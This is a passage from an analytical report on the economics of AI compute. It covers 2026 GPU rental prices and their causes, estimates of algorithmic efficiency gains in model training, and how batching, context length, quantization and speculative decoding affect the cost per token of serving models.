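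That is a large setback for anyone whose work needs a fixed number of FLOP, but it matters less if the work needs fewer FLOP over time. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the illustrative rate used earlier, a task would still have cost about 12% less in March than in October.

### The autumn of 2026

Prices kept rising in the summer. Amazon raised the price of reserving its most powerful NVIDIA GPUs by 20% in July, citing supply and demand, Arpu reported. Ornn, a trading platform for computing capacity that publishes indexes of completed rentals, put the H100 at $3.28 an hour on 7 September, 22% higher than a month before. According to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), companies that couldn't get enough Blackwell chips had turned to the older H100.

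The H100 soon gave up much of that gain. The mid-October figure of $2.74 was only 4.6% above the same index's reading 30 days earlier, which must therefore have been about $2.62. The newer chips went much higher:

| Chip | 7 September | Autumn peak | 23 November | 28 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.28 | – | – | $2.95 |
| H200 | $4.56 | $7.77 (11 November) | $6.53 | $6.88 |
| B200 | $6.75 | $9.95 (8 November) | $9.07 | $9.52 |
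| B300 | – | $14.30 (mid-October) | $10.87 | $10.85 |

The 23 November figures come from Ornn, as reported in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a repost of a story by the Chinese financial news service Cailianshe. The peaks are calculated from the percentage falls in the same story. The last column gives the implied prices reported in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), so small differences between the last two columns may not mean much.

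The most discussed sign of a cooling rental market came from SpaceX, which rents chips to Anthropic and Google. According to Parekh, SemiAnalysis told clients in late November that SpaceX had cut the rent of small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–12. Small customers now pay about the same as large ones, so the premium they had paid for scarce chips has largely gone. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX is offering for early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour.

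According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the company's average GPU rent was rising. Deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, he said, but tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. Musk has an obvious interest in saying so, but his account is compatible with that of SemiAnalysis, which described cuts only for small clusters.

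### Did moving to a newer chip buy more FLOP?

The B200's peak 16-bit speed is about 2.2 times the H100's, so it gives renters more FLOP per dollar only if its rent is less than 2.2 times the H100's.

On 7 September, renting a B200 cost 2.06 times as much as renting an H100 and provided about 7% more FLOP per dollar. By 28 November it cost 3.2 times as much and provided about 30% less. In mid-October, when the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour, the B200 would have had to rent for about $6 to match the H100's FLOP per dollar. The B200's rent was $6.75 in early September and almost $10 in early November, so in October it was very probably well above $6. At the midpoint of those two rents, a renter who moved from the H100 to the B200 would have got 28% less FLOP per dollar.

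Yet customers had good reasons to compete for B200s. The B200 can do 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 can't. That roughly doubles its advantage in peak speed and would have made it the better buy even in late November. Peak speed also doesn't reflect the gains from faster memory and better connections. Live in the Future puts the training throughput of the GB200, which uses the same generation of GPU, at roughly 2.5 times the H100's, still too little to justify the November rents. The gap is much wider for running large models. DeepSeek R1's tokens, for example, cost an owner about a seventh as much on the GB200 as on the H100. A renter running agents on a large model could therefore pay less per token on Blackwell despite paying more per FLOP.

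### What caused the shortage

SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand from agents that work through many steps in parallel and from image and video generation. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about three months later, largely because of its coding agent, Claude Code. SemiAnalysis also argues that customers will tolerate much higher rents because AI tools return five to ten times what they cost. That estimate draws on the firm's own heavy use of Claude and is hard to generalise.

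Existing customers then made the shortage worse by keeping the capacity they had, including on-demand capacity, which was sold out from February. AI developers renewed their rentals of old H100 and H200 clusters, so few of those chips came back on the market. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, a small order, half the providers it asked had none. Some buyers bid $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market. Such hoarding can make underlying demand look larger than it is, and it can reverse quickly if customers stop worrying about getting chips later.

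Higher memory prices affected rents indirectly, because an H100 that is already running needs no new memory but a new server does. SemiAnalysis estimated that in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their own prices by more than the extra cost. As a result, some operators delayed or dropped new clusters, which left more customers competing for the old ones. This explanation fits the timing well, since the steepest rise in contract rents began in January, when memory prices jumped.

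Financing works in a similar way. *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*, by 李, reports a discussion of it between Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, and Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, at a conference on 23 October. Some neoclouds were paying almost 15% on unsecured bonds. Repaying a five-year loan costs about 29% more each year at 15% interest than at 5%, and the owner has to recover the difference from rents or not build. Patel said that companies other than hyperscalers account for nearly half of construction demand and struggle to borrow unless a hyperscaler commits to long-term purchases. Financing can't explain much of the rise in early 2026, but it may limit supply later.

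A power shortage looks like a weaker explanation for the price rise. Patel thinks developers can partly make up for a lack of grid power by running gas turbines, engines and fuel cells on site. He considers memory and substrates, the boards on which chips are mounted, more serious limits. The high-bandwidth memory in AI chips takes three to four times as many silicon wafers to make as the same amount of ordinary memory.

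### Rents and the cost of production

The rise in H100 rents mostly reflects scarcity and has little to do with what chips cost to make. The owners had already paid for their H100s, which became no more expensive to run. Rents have to cover the cost of production only in the long run, because companies stop building if they don't. During a shortage, rents can stay far above that cost until enough new chips arrive.

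*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what data-centre owners earn per megawatt of capacity from contracts of different lengths, which gives an idea of the gap. The right-hand column converts these figures to earnings per chip, using SemiAnalysis' rate of about 480 GB300 chips per megawatt. The conversion is approximate because not every contract is for that chip.

| Commitment | Revenue per megawatt per year | Approximate rent per GPU-hour |
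|---|---|---|
| Three to six months (CoreWeave) | about $40 million | $9.50 |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period (SpaceX, estimated by HSBC) | $22–50 million | $5.20–11.90 |
| Three years (IREN) | over $20 million | over $4.75 |
| Five years (several companies) | $9.7–18.7 million | $2.30–4.45 |
| Construction cost spread over five years | $8.6–11.4 million | $2.05–2.70 |

Short-term customers pay around four times the construction cost, while the cheapest five-year contract barely covers it. Scarcity explains part of the difference, but an owner who rents for three months also charges for the risk that rents will collapse before they recover the cost of the chips.

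For the same reason, a rental index can be a poor guide to what an AI developer pays. A jump in spot rents has little effect on a company with five-year contracts until it needs more capacity than it reserved, as Anthropic did when it bought expensive short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026. Token prices can even move in the opposite direction to rents. Ornn's data show B200 rents rising 48% from late August to late November while the average price of Anthropic's tokens fell from $1.46 to $0.75 per million.

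### Will the scarcity last?

The argument that high prices won't last rests mainly on new supply. JPMorgan, quoted by Parekh, expected shipments of AI chips to grow from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. New American rules also stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, which should leave more chips for customers in the United States. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply". In the same outlet's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers say some startups may have committed to more servers than they need. If so, the hoarding of early 2026 has started to reverse.

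Demand has also been less steady. Figures from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, show that its customers' spending on tokens grew by 42% in July but by less than 2% in October. In mid-November it was up 12% on the month before.

Patel and Rasgon think that limits on chip supply could persist into 2028, because much of the new manufacturing space won't open until 2028 or 2029. Dell's chief operating officer said that demand would exceed supply by more in 2027 than in 2026, though Dell sells the servers and so has an interest in predicting strong demand. SemiAnalysis still assumes a rent of about $12 an hour for the GB300 and thinks new Blackwell projects will earn good returns.

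SemiAnalysis has nevertheless cut its forecast of world spending on AI chips in 2028 from $1.04 trillion to $758 billion, according to *SemiAnalysis重磅报告来袭！美国芯片或会过剩 已看到价格降温迹象* (马, 2026). The firm blames weaker demand, tighter financing and political resistance to data centres. The effect on rents is unclear because weaker demand lowers them, while a smaller supply of chips helps keep them up.

The premium for small, immediate rentals looks temporary, and much of it has already gone. Rental prices look much less likely to return to their 2025 levels in the near term. SpaceX, which has 50,000 chips to rent out, is offering H200s for early 2027 at $5 an hour. This is the closest thing to a forward price, and it is 23% below the market rate of 23 November but 10% above the rate of early September.

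## Training experiments: how models came to need less computation for the same result

The number of FLOP needed for a given result has fallen, independently of chip prices, because developers have learned to get the same performance from smaller and better-trained models. Researchers measure this algorithmic efficiency mostly in training, by comparing how much computation it took to reach a fixed level of performance at different dates. If a score that took 100 units of computation one year takes 25 the next, efficiency has improved fourfold.

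Estimates of how quickly language models come to need less computation for the same result vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, while a recent experiment found a factor of less than 2.

### Retraining image classifiers

The most direct approach is to retrain old and new designs and compare them. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they trained a series of newer designs and AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. They noted when each newer design matched AlexNet's accuracy, which meant having the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of images. They calculated each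 design's training computation by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and by the number of passes.

EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet to reach the same result, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period. Efficiency improved faster in machine translation, by 61 times in three years.

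Even this direct measurement depends on judgement calls. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. The experiment also measures only the computation needed to repeat an old result. The methods of 2012 might have needed far more than 44 times as much computation to match the best classifiers of 2019.

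### Fitting curves to published language models

Retraining hundreds of language models would be expensive, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used results that others had mostly already published. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of text it trained on:

**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

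L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model size and unlimited data, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the data. Ho and colleagues then added a time trend that multiplies N and D each by a fixed factor every year, so a newer model performs like an older one with more parameters and more data. Those factors give the rate of progress.

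Fitting the equation to 231 models from 2012 to 2023 gave an estimate that the computation needed for a fixed loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7 times a year, or 1.8 to 6.3 times across the interval. This figure is still standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a range of 2 to 6 times a year.

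Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a total gain of about 22,000 times, but Ho and colleagues observed no gain as large as 10,000 times between actual models in their data. They also warned that some innovations might help only large models, and that their method couldn't separate better training text from better use of the same text. Later work found that both problems were serious.

### Removing innovations one at a time

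Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. They used ablation, replacing one component of a modern model with its older equivalent and measuring how much more computation the model then needed for training. They tested several components, including the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and the way the model keeps track of word order.

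Most of the changes saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains together would give a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, but the changes combined gave only 7.9-fold because their gains overlapped. Adding rough estimates from other studies for untested changes, such as better data, still left the total below 100-fold.

They then looked for gains that grow with scale. The main candidate was the transformer, the design that replaced the LSTM and underlies nearly all current language models. They trained both at a range of small sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget, gave a 352-fold advantage for an early transformer.

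Another gain came from a corrected scaling law. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most additional computation into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues used a model named Chinchilla to show that the amount of training data should grow as fast as the number of parameters. The correction hardly matters for small models, but at the 2023 scale it reduces the computation needed for the same result by a factor of 3.7.

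Together with the smaller innovations, these two changes give a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1 times a year. The two changes account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The total is uncertain because the largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the estimate extrapolates beyond them by a factor of more than 100,000. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a gain of 6,930 times from the same work, presumably from an earlier version.

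If the finding is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions came from just two, whose benefits grew as developers used more computation for training. The measured rate of progress would then depend on which model is used as the baseline. If developers trained the same modern design with more computation each year, its efficiency would rise by 63% a year relative to the LSTM but wouldn't rise at all relative to an ordinary transformer.

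Small developers would also have gained much less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have reduced the computation needed by a factor of only 20, less than the factor of 32 from Moore's law. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they get ahead of the available training computation.

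### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies mostly measure performance on benchmarks, which reflects what users want better than loss does. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, which lets them compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Their main estimate is that efficiency improves by a factor of 6 each year, and their alternative methods give factors of 10 and 20.

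*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It separated the progress shared by all developers from the advantages of particular companies. Between early 2023 and late 2024, shared progress reduced the computation needed for the same score by a factor of 7.5, or about 3.5 per year.

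The companies' own methods also reduced the computation needed. Among major developers, the smallest amount of training computation used to reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold over the period. Within companies, the model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as the model at the 10th, so comparing two individual models can give almost any rate of progress.

In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han published a controlled experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose one publicly known training recipe and one public collection of text for each of several years from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two, with budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text reduced the computation needed for the same result by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by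 a factor of 3.7. Using both reduced it by a factor of only about 15, or 1.57 per year, well below the 44 that multiplying the two gains would give.

Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 and 2025 studies above, gave a much higher estimate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. Unlike the other estimates, this one is meant to cover all stages of training.

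| Source | Method | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Retrained image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Scaling law fitted to 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Ablations, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined scale of 38 benchmarks | 6 times |
| Mertens and colleagues | Regression on 809 models, shared progress only | about 3.5 times |
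| Patel and Han | Small models retrained with each year's recipes and text, 2019–2025 | 1.6 times |
| Epoch AI | Judgement covering all stages of training | 10 times |

### Why the estimates disagree

The experiments give lower rates than the studies of published models, and there is good reason to suspect that both are off. Newer published models tend to use more computation as well as better methods, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The 2024 study also assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given date. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill argued that dropping this assumption could make the rate as much as nine times slower.

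Drawing a line through the models that used the least training computation at each ability level avoids some of these assumptions but leaves very few data points. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolating from that pair alone would give a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year.

The experiments use very little computation, so they can miss innovations that help only in large models. They also leave out private methods and data. Patel and Han add that many changes to model design were valuable because they kept very large training runs from failing, a benefit that doesn't show up in small runs.

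Data explains another part of the gap. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argued that better training text accounts for most of what researchers had credited to algorithms, though he also saw signs that new designs were starting to matter more. Patel and Han's evidence supports him for small models, but they suspect that careful filtering matters less for large ones, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well.

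Training on text chosen to resemble a benchmark raises a model's benchmark score more than its usefulness at work, so a study based on benchmarks can overstate the saving in computation for an agent. A study based on loss largely avoids this problem but can miss real improvements in reasoning or coding.

Most estimates also miss much of post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text (pretraining). It includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains therefore came from post-training alone. Some of those gains came from better methods and some from more computation, but developers publish too little to tell how much each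 contributed.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critique revised in February 2026, compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, which cost $73 to train and matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. As a rough guess, it splits the 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for software tuned to the hardware, 5 for better learning methods and 8 for better data. Without the cheaper hardware, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9 times a year. That is close to the experimental estimates and far below 10 times a year.

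The same critique warns against counting gains twice. Suppose a company runs its training at 60% utilisation, then buys more chips, and utilisation drops to 40% because the larger system is harder to coordinate. If its engineers bring utilisation back to 60%, the company may record a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. But anyone who multiplies that gain by the growth in chips counts the same computation twice.

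The best-supported estimate is an efficiency gain of 2 to 3 times a year from pretraining. The rate could be higher with post-training included, but Epoch AI itself notes that its best guess of 10 times a year looks strange. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although their designs aren't very different.

### From a training gain to a cheaper agent

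A threefold training gain doesn't make an agent three times cheaper to run. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token: two to run the model and about four to work out how to adjust its weights. The total is therefore 6 × N × D. The rule that came out of the Chinchilla work is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter, so D = 20N and

**training FLOP = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²**

Training computation rises with the square of model size, while the finished model uses 2N FLOP to process each token, where N is its number of parameters. If a better method reaches the same performance with a third of the training FLOP, the model is smaller by a factor of the square root of three, or about 1.7.

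If all 100 billion parameters of the model in the earlier worked example are active, it needs 2 trillion training tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the rule. After a threefold training gain, 4 × 10²³ FLOP is enough for the same result, and the model that fits that much computation has about 58 billion parameters. A million tokens then cost $0.44 instead of $0.76. A twofold training gain would cut the cost per token by a factor of 1.4, and a tenfold gain by 3.2.

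The square-root rule assumes that developers split each gain evenly between a smaller model and less data, but EfficientNet-b0's gain was far from even. It took 44 times less computation to train because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the data and only 2 times less arithmetic per image. The rule predicts 6.6 times less arithmetic per image. But when Hernandez and Brown looked at computation per image directly, they found an 18-fold improvement in five years with a different design, ShuffleNet, so running costs can fall about as fast as training costs if designers aim for that.

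Language models also seem to have done better than the square root. Estimates based on token prices suggest that, excluding hardware gains, the cost of running a model at fixed performance has fallen about as fast as the cost of training one. Tadepalli combines one of these estimates with three based on training and arrives at a fall of 2.5 times a year.

Reasoning models complicate the conversion because they perform better by writing long chains of intermediate steps. Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests by as much as a tenfold increase in training efficiency would have improved them. A larger model would need about 3.2 times as many parameters to match that improvement. Reasoning therefore saves computation at run time only if the model writes less than about 3.2 times as many tokens, and on hard problems it often writes far more.

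These studies also test conditions that differ from agents' work. Patel and Han trained their models to handle 2,048 tokens at a time, while an agent's record can easily reach 50,000. Methods that reduce the computation needed for long records could help agents a great deal, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists them as important and can't quantify their benefit.

### Training a small model for longer

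In a 2025 analysis of token prices, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues argue that the cost of serving a model depends mainly on its number of active parameters, which affects memory traffic as well as arithmetic. Developers can reduce that number further than the square-root rule suggests in several ways, which are separate from the techniques that speed up an existing model.

The simplest method is to train a smaller model on more text than the 20-token rule recommends, a practice called overtraining. The rule minimizes the training computation needed for a given performance, but it doesn't count the computation needed to run the model afterwards. According to a 2023 study cited by Tadepalli, cutting inference computation tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training computation.

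Patel and Han say that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained. If that means 100 times as many tokens per parameter, the exchange rate implies models three to five times smaller than under the rule, trained with five to ten times as much compute. For the 100-billion-parameter example, the compute saved in inference would equal the extra training compute after roughly 30 to 80 trillion tokens. That is 30 to 80 million software tasks, if a task that takes a person an hour uses a million tokens. The break-even point probably comes sooner in practice, because chips tend to achieve lower utilisation in inference than in training, so each FLOP saved there is worth more.

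Overtraining is easy to justify for a popular model, but not for one with few users. It also requires more text, and good text is limited. The smaller model in the example would need 40 to 60 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion.

### Distillation

In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, called the teacher. The teacher's output is often easier to learn from than ordinary text. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training computation.

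Training the student thus took less than a thirtieth of the computation, while the computation per token fell by a factor of only about 1.7. The training figure also excludes the computation used for the teacher, which the student depends on. Leaving it out is reasonable if a developer already has the teacher or spreads that computation over many students. But studies typically count only the student's own training, which inflates estimates of algorithmic progress. This may help explain why Mertens and colleagues rate Microsoft's models about 60 times as efficient as those of small developers, since Microsoft trained its small Phi models heavily on text written by larger models.

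Distillation lowers the cost of abilities that a larger model already has, but it can't advance the frontier by itself. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes it as the main reason inference has become cheaper at fixed quality, since each new frontier model is a better teacher for small models. If so, cheap agents depend on developers continuing to pay for expensive frontier models.

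### Mixture-of-experts designs

A mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek R1 uses only some of its weights for each token, so it does about an eighteenth of the arithmetic of an ordinary model with the same 671 billion parameters. The ordinary model would perform better, however, so the saving at equal performance is smaller. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a mixture-of-experts model needs about half the training computation to match an ordinary model, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the best versions may need only a third.

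The design needs a lot of memory because the unused weights must still be ready for the next token. At 8 bits each, R1's weights take up 671 gigabytes, more than eight H100s can hold. A company with heavy traffic can share that memory among many users at once, but someone running a single agent on their own hardware needs all of it for that one agent.

These models also need more training text. *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026), slides from a talk at Berkeley, says that the amount they need grows with total rather than active parameters, and that repeating text more than about twice harms them more than it harms ordinary models. Overtraining also uses more text, so both methods draw on the same limited supply.

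### Why the best models did not shrink

Developers can use a gain in training efficiency to train the same model for less money or a better model for the same money. At the frontier they have mostly chosen better models, and they have also increased their budgets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in training computation for the largest models at about 5 times a year. Under the 20-token rule, that growth alone would make a frontier model 2.2 times as large each year, and each token would take 2.2 times as much computation. Overtraining and mixture-of-experts designs have slowed the growth in computation per token.

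Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance to the amount of training computation. GPT-4.5, the best-scoring model in their last period, used almost 5,000 times as much as Llama 2 70B, the best in their first. Better methods mattered much more below the frontier, where they let small models reach scores that had once required large ones.

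## Serving measurements: how many tokens a chip delivers

A chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so halving a model's FLOP per token doesn't necessarily halve the cost of running it. The cost of a token therefore also depends on how many users share the chip, how much text is in the model's context and how fast each user wants the answer.

### Why peak speed is a poor guide

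A model handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt. All of the prompt's tokens are available at once, so the chip can load a weight from memory once and use it for thousands of tokens. In the second, called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. With a single user, the chip has to load every active weight again for each token.

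*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a standard formula, the roofline model, to describe the limit:

**achievable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (memory bandwidth × FLOP per byte loaded)**

Prefill does many operations on each byte, so arithmetic speed usually limits it. Decode for one user does only two operations per weight. The H100 can load 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so with 8-bit (one-byte) weights, it can do at most 6.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s in decode, about 0.3% of its peak 8-bit speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

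Suppose a model has 50 billion parameters, all active, stored at 8 bits each. The weights take up 50 gigabytes, which the H100 can load 67 times a second. One user therefore gets 67 tokens a second, or about 241,000 an hour. At a rent of $2.74 an hour, a million tokens cost about $11.

Processing input tokens is far cheaper than generating output tokens. If the chip reaches half its peak speed during prefill, which Erdil considers plausible, it processes a million input tokens in 100 seconds, for about 8 cents.

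### Batching

A chip can use each weight it loads for many users at once, which is called batching. If 64 users share the chip in the example, each pass through the weights produces 64 tokens instead of one. The arithmetic takes about 3 milliseconds at peak speed, while loading the weights takes 15. The chip does both at the same time, so the extra users don't slow it down. Output rises to about 4,300 tokens a second, and the cost falls to $0.18 per million tokens.

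The saving continues until the arithmetic takes as long as the loading. Erdil gives the batch size at which this happens:

**best batch size = bytes per weight × peak FLOP/s ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)**

In the example, this is about 300 users, and the cost would be about 4 cents per million tokens. Adding users beyond that makes everyone wait longer without lowering the cost. Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches to get the full benefit, because different users' tokens use different weights.

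Real systems gain less from batching than the ideal case. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* cites a test on Nvidia A800s in which going from 8 to 48 simultaneous requests cut the cost by a factor of 2.6, while perfect batching would have cut it by a factor of 6. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) found that output levelled off at large batch sizes even though the arithmetic units were far from fully used. In similar tests with long contexts, *SLIM* (2026) measured memory traffic, much of which is not weights, at close to 80% of the maximum on average, with peaks near 100%.

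### How long contexts use up the gain

A model stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written, so it doesn't have to recalculate them. This store is called the KV cache. According to *PipeMax* (2026), 512 users with 1,024 tokens each need about 133 gigabytes of cache on Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. That is roughly 250 kilobytes per token.

The chip has to load a user's whole KV cache to write each new token. Users share the weights but not their stored contexts, so batching doesn't spread this part of the cost. Stored contexts also take up space. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the weights in the example leave 30 of them free. At 250 kilobytes per token, the results are:

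| Stored context per user | Users served | Data loaded per pass | Tokens per second per user | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 64 | 50 GB | 67 | $0.18 |
| 1,000 tokens | 64 | 66 GB | 51 | $0.23 |
| 10,000 tokens | 12 | 80 GB | 42 | $1.51 |
| 50,000 tokens | 2 | 75 GB | 45 | $8.52 |

At 50,000 tokens of context, the length of the agent's record in the earlier example, only two users fit on the chip. Serving one user alone with that much context would cost about $14.20 per million tokens, so batching the two saves only 40%. These figures are optimistic because they are based on full memory bandwidth, while Erdil assumes that chips sustain 75% of it.

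Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, which stores about 360 kilobytes per token of context. With a context of 100,000 tokens, the chip loads 36 gigabytes for every token it writes. On an H100 rented at $2 an hour, that loading alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens, no matter how many users share the weights.

### What each technique saves

Providers can reduce these costs in several ways. The next table shows four of them, applied one at a time to the case with 50,000 tokens of context.

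| Change | Users served | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | $8.52 |
| Weights stored at 4 bits instead of 8 | 4 | $4.26 |
| Speculative decoding, about 3.4 tokens per pass | 2 | $2.53 |
| Stored context compressed to 60 KB per token | 10 | $1.82 |
| Only a tenth of the stored context loaded | 2 | $5.96 |

Lower-precision weights use fewer bits, so they load faster and leave more memory for stored context. In the example, 4-bit weights free 25 gigabytes, enough for two more users. Erdil calculates that going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights cuts the cost of serving Llama 3 70B from $0.70 to $0.23 per million tokens and makes serving faster.

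Lower precision reduces accuracy. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) measured eight models and found that going from 16 to 4 bits cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5 but lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points each time the number of bits halved. On a test of graduate-level knowledge, Qwen3-14B fell from 54.5% at 16 bits to 49.0% at 4 bits. A 4-billion-parameter model from the same family, which takes up about as much memory at 16 bits as Qwen3-14B does at 4, scored 48.5%, only half a point lower.

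**Speculative decoding.** A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Checking is cheap because the large model can process the drafted tokens together, as it does with a prompt. It accepts or rejects each token by a rule that leaves the probabilities of the final text exactly as they would have been without the draft. If it accepts each token with probability a and the draft has k tokens, Erdil gives the expected number of tokens per pass as:

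**tokens per pass = (1 − aᵏ) ÷ (1 − a)**

Typical acceptance rates are 70% to 90%. At an 80% rate with five drafted tokens, the large model produces about 3.4 tokens per pass. The $2.53 in the table does not include the cost of drafting.

The saving can be much larger when users want fast replies. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, tested a variant in which the large model drafts its own tokens. For DeepSeek R1 at 150 tokens a second per user, drafting reduced the cost from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens. Without drafting, a provider can reach that speed only by serving very few users at a time. Drafting lets the model produce several tokens per pass, so the provider can reach the same speed while serving a large batch of users.

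Speculative decoding uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle, so it helps less with large batches, which leave little capacity idle. It also helps less with mixture-of-experts models, because the drafted tokens may need different experts and the chip then has to load more weights.

**Compressing and paging stored context.** Model designers can shrink the KV cache by having parts of the model share stored values or by storing a compressed version. DeepSeek-V3 uses compression and needs only about 60 kilobytes per token. In the example, this makes room for ten users instead of two, the largest saving in the table. The design also needs more arithmetic. Erdil finds that arithmetic can become the limit for such models at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens. Once it does, further compression wouldn't help. Developers also have to choose the design before training.

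Paging works with existing models. The serving program allocates memory in small blocks as each user's context grows, instead of reserving one long stretch for the longest possible context. More users fit because less memory sits empty, but the chip still loads just as much data for each token.

**Sparse attention.** Some models load only the stored tokens that seem most relevant to the next one. If the model in the example loads a tenth of the context, the cost falls by only 30%, because the rest still takes up memory, so the chip still has room for only two users. Choosing the tokens also takes computation. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes a setup for the Chinese model GLM-5.1 in which one GPU out of eight selects the tokens and the other seven do the main calculation. Qwen3.5 avoids the storage problem in some of its layers by keeping a summary that doesn't grow with the context.

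### Reusing prompts

At each step, an agent's program resends a record that is mostly unchanged. With prompt caching, the provider keeps the KV cache, so the model needs to process only the new part.

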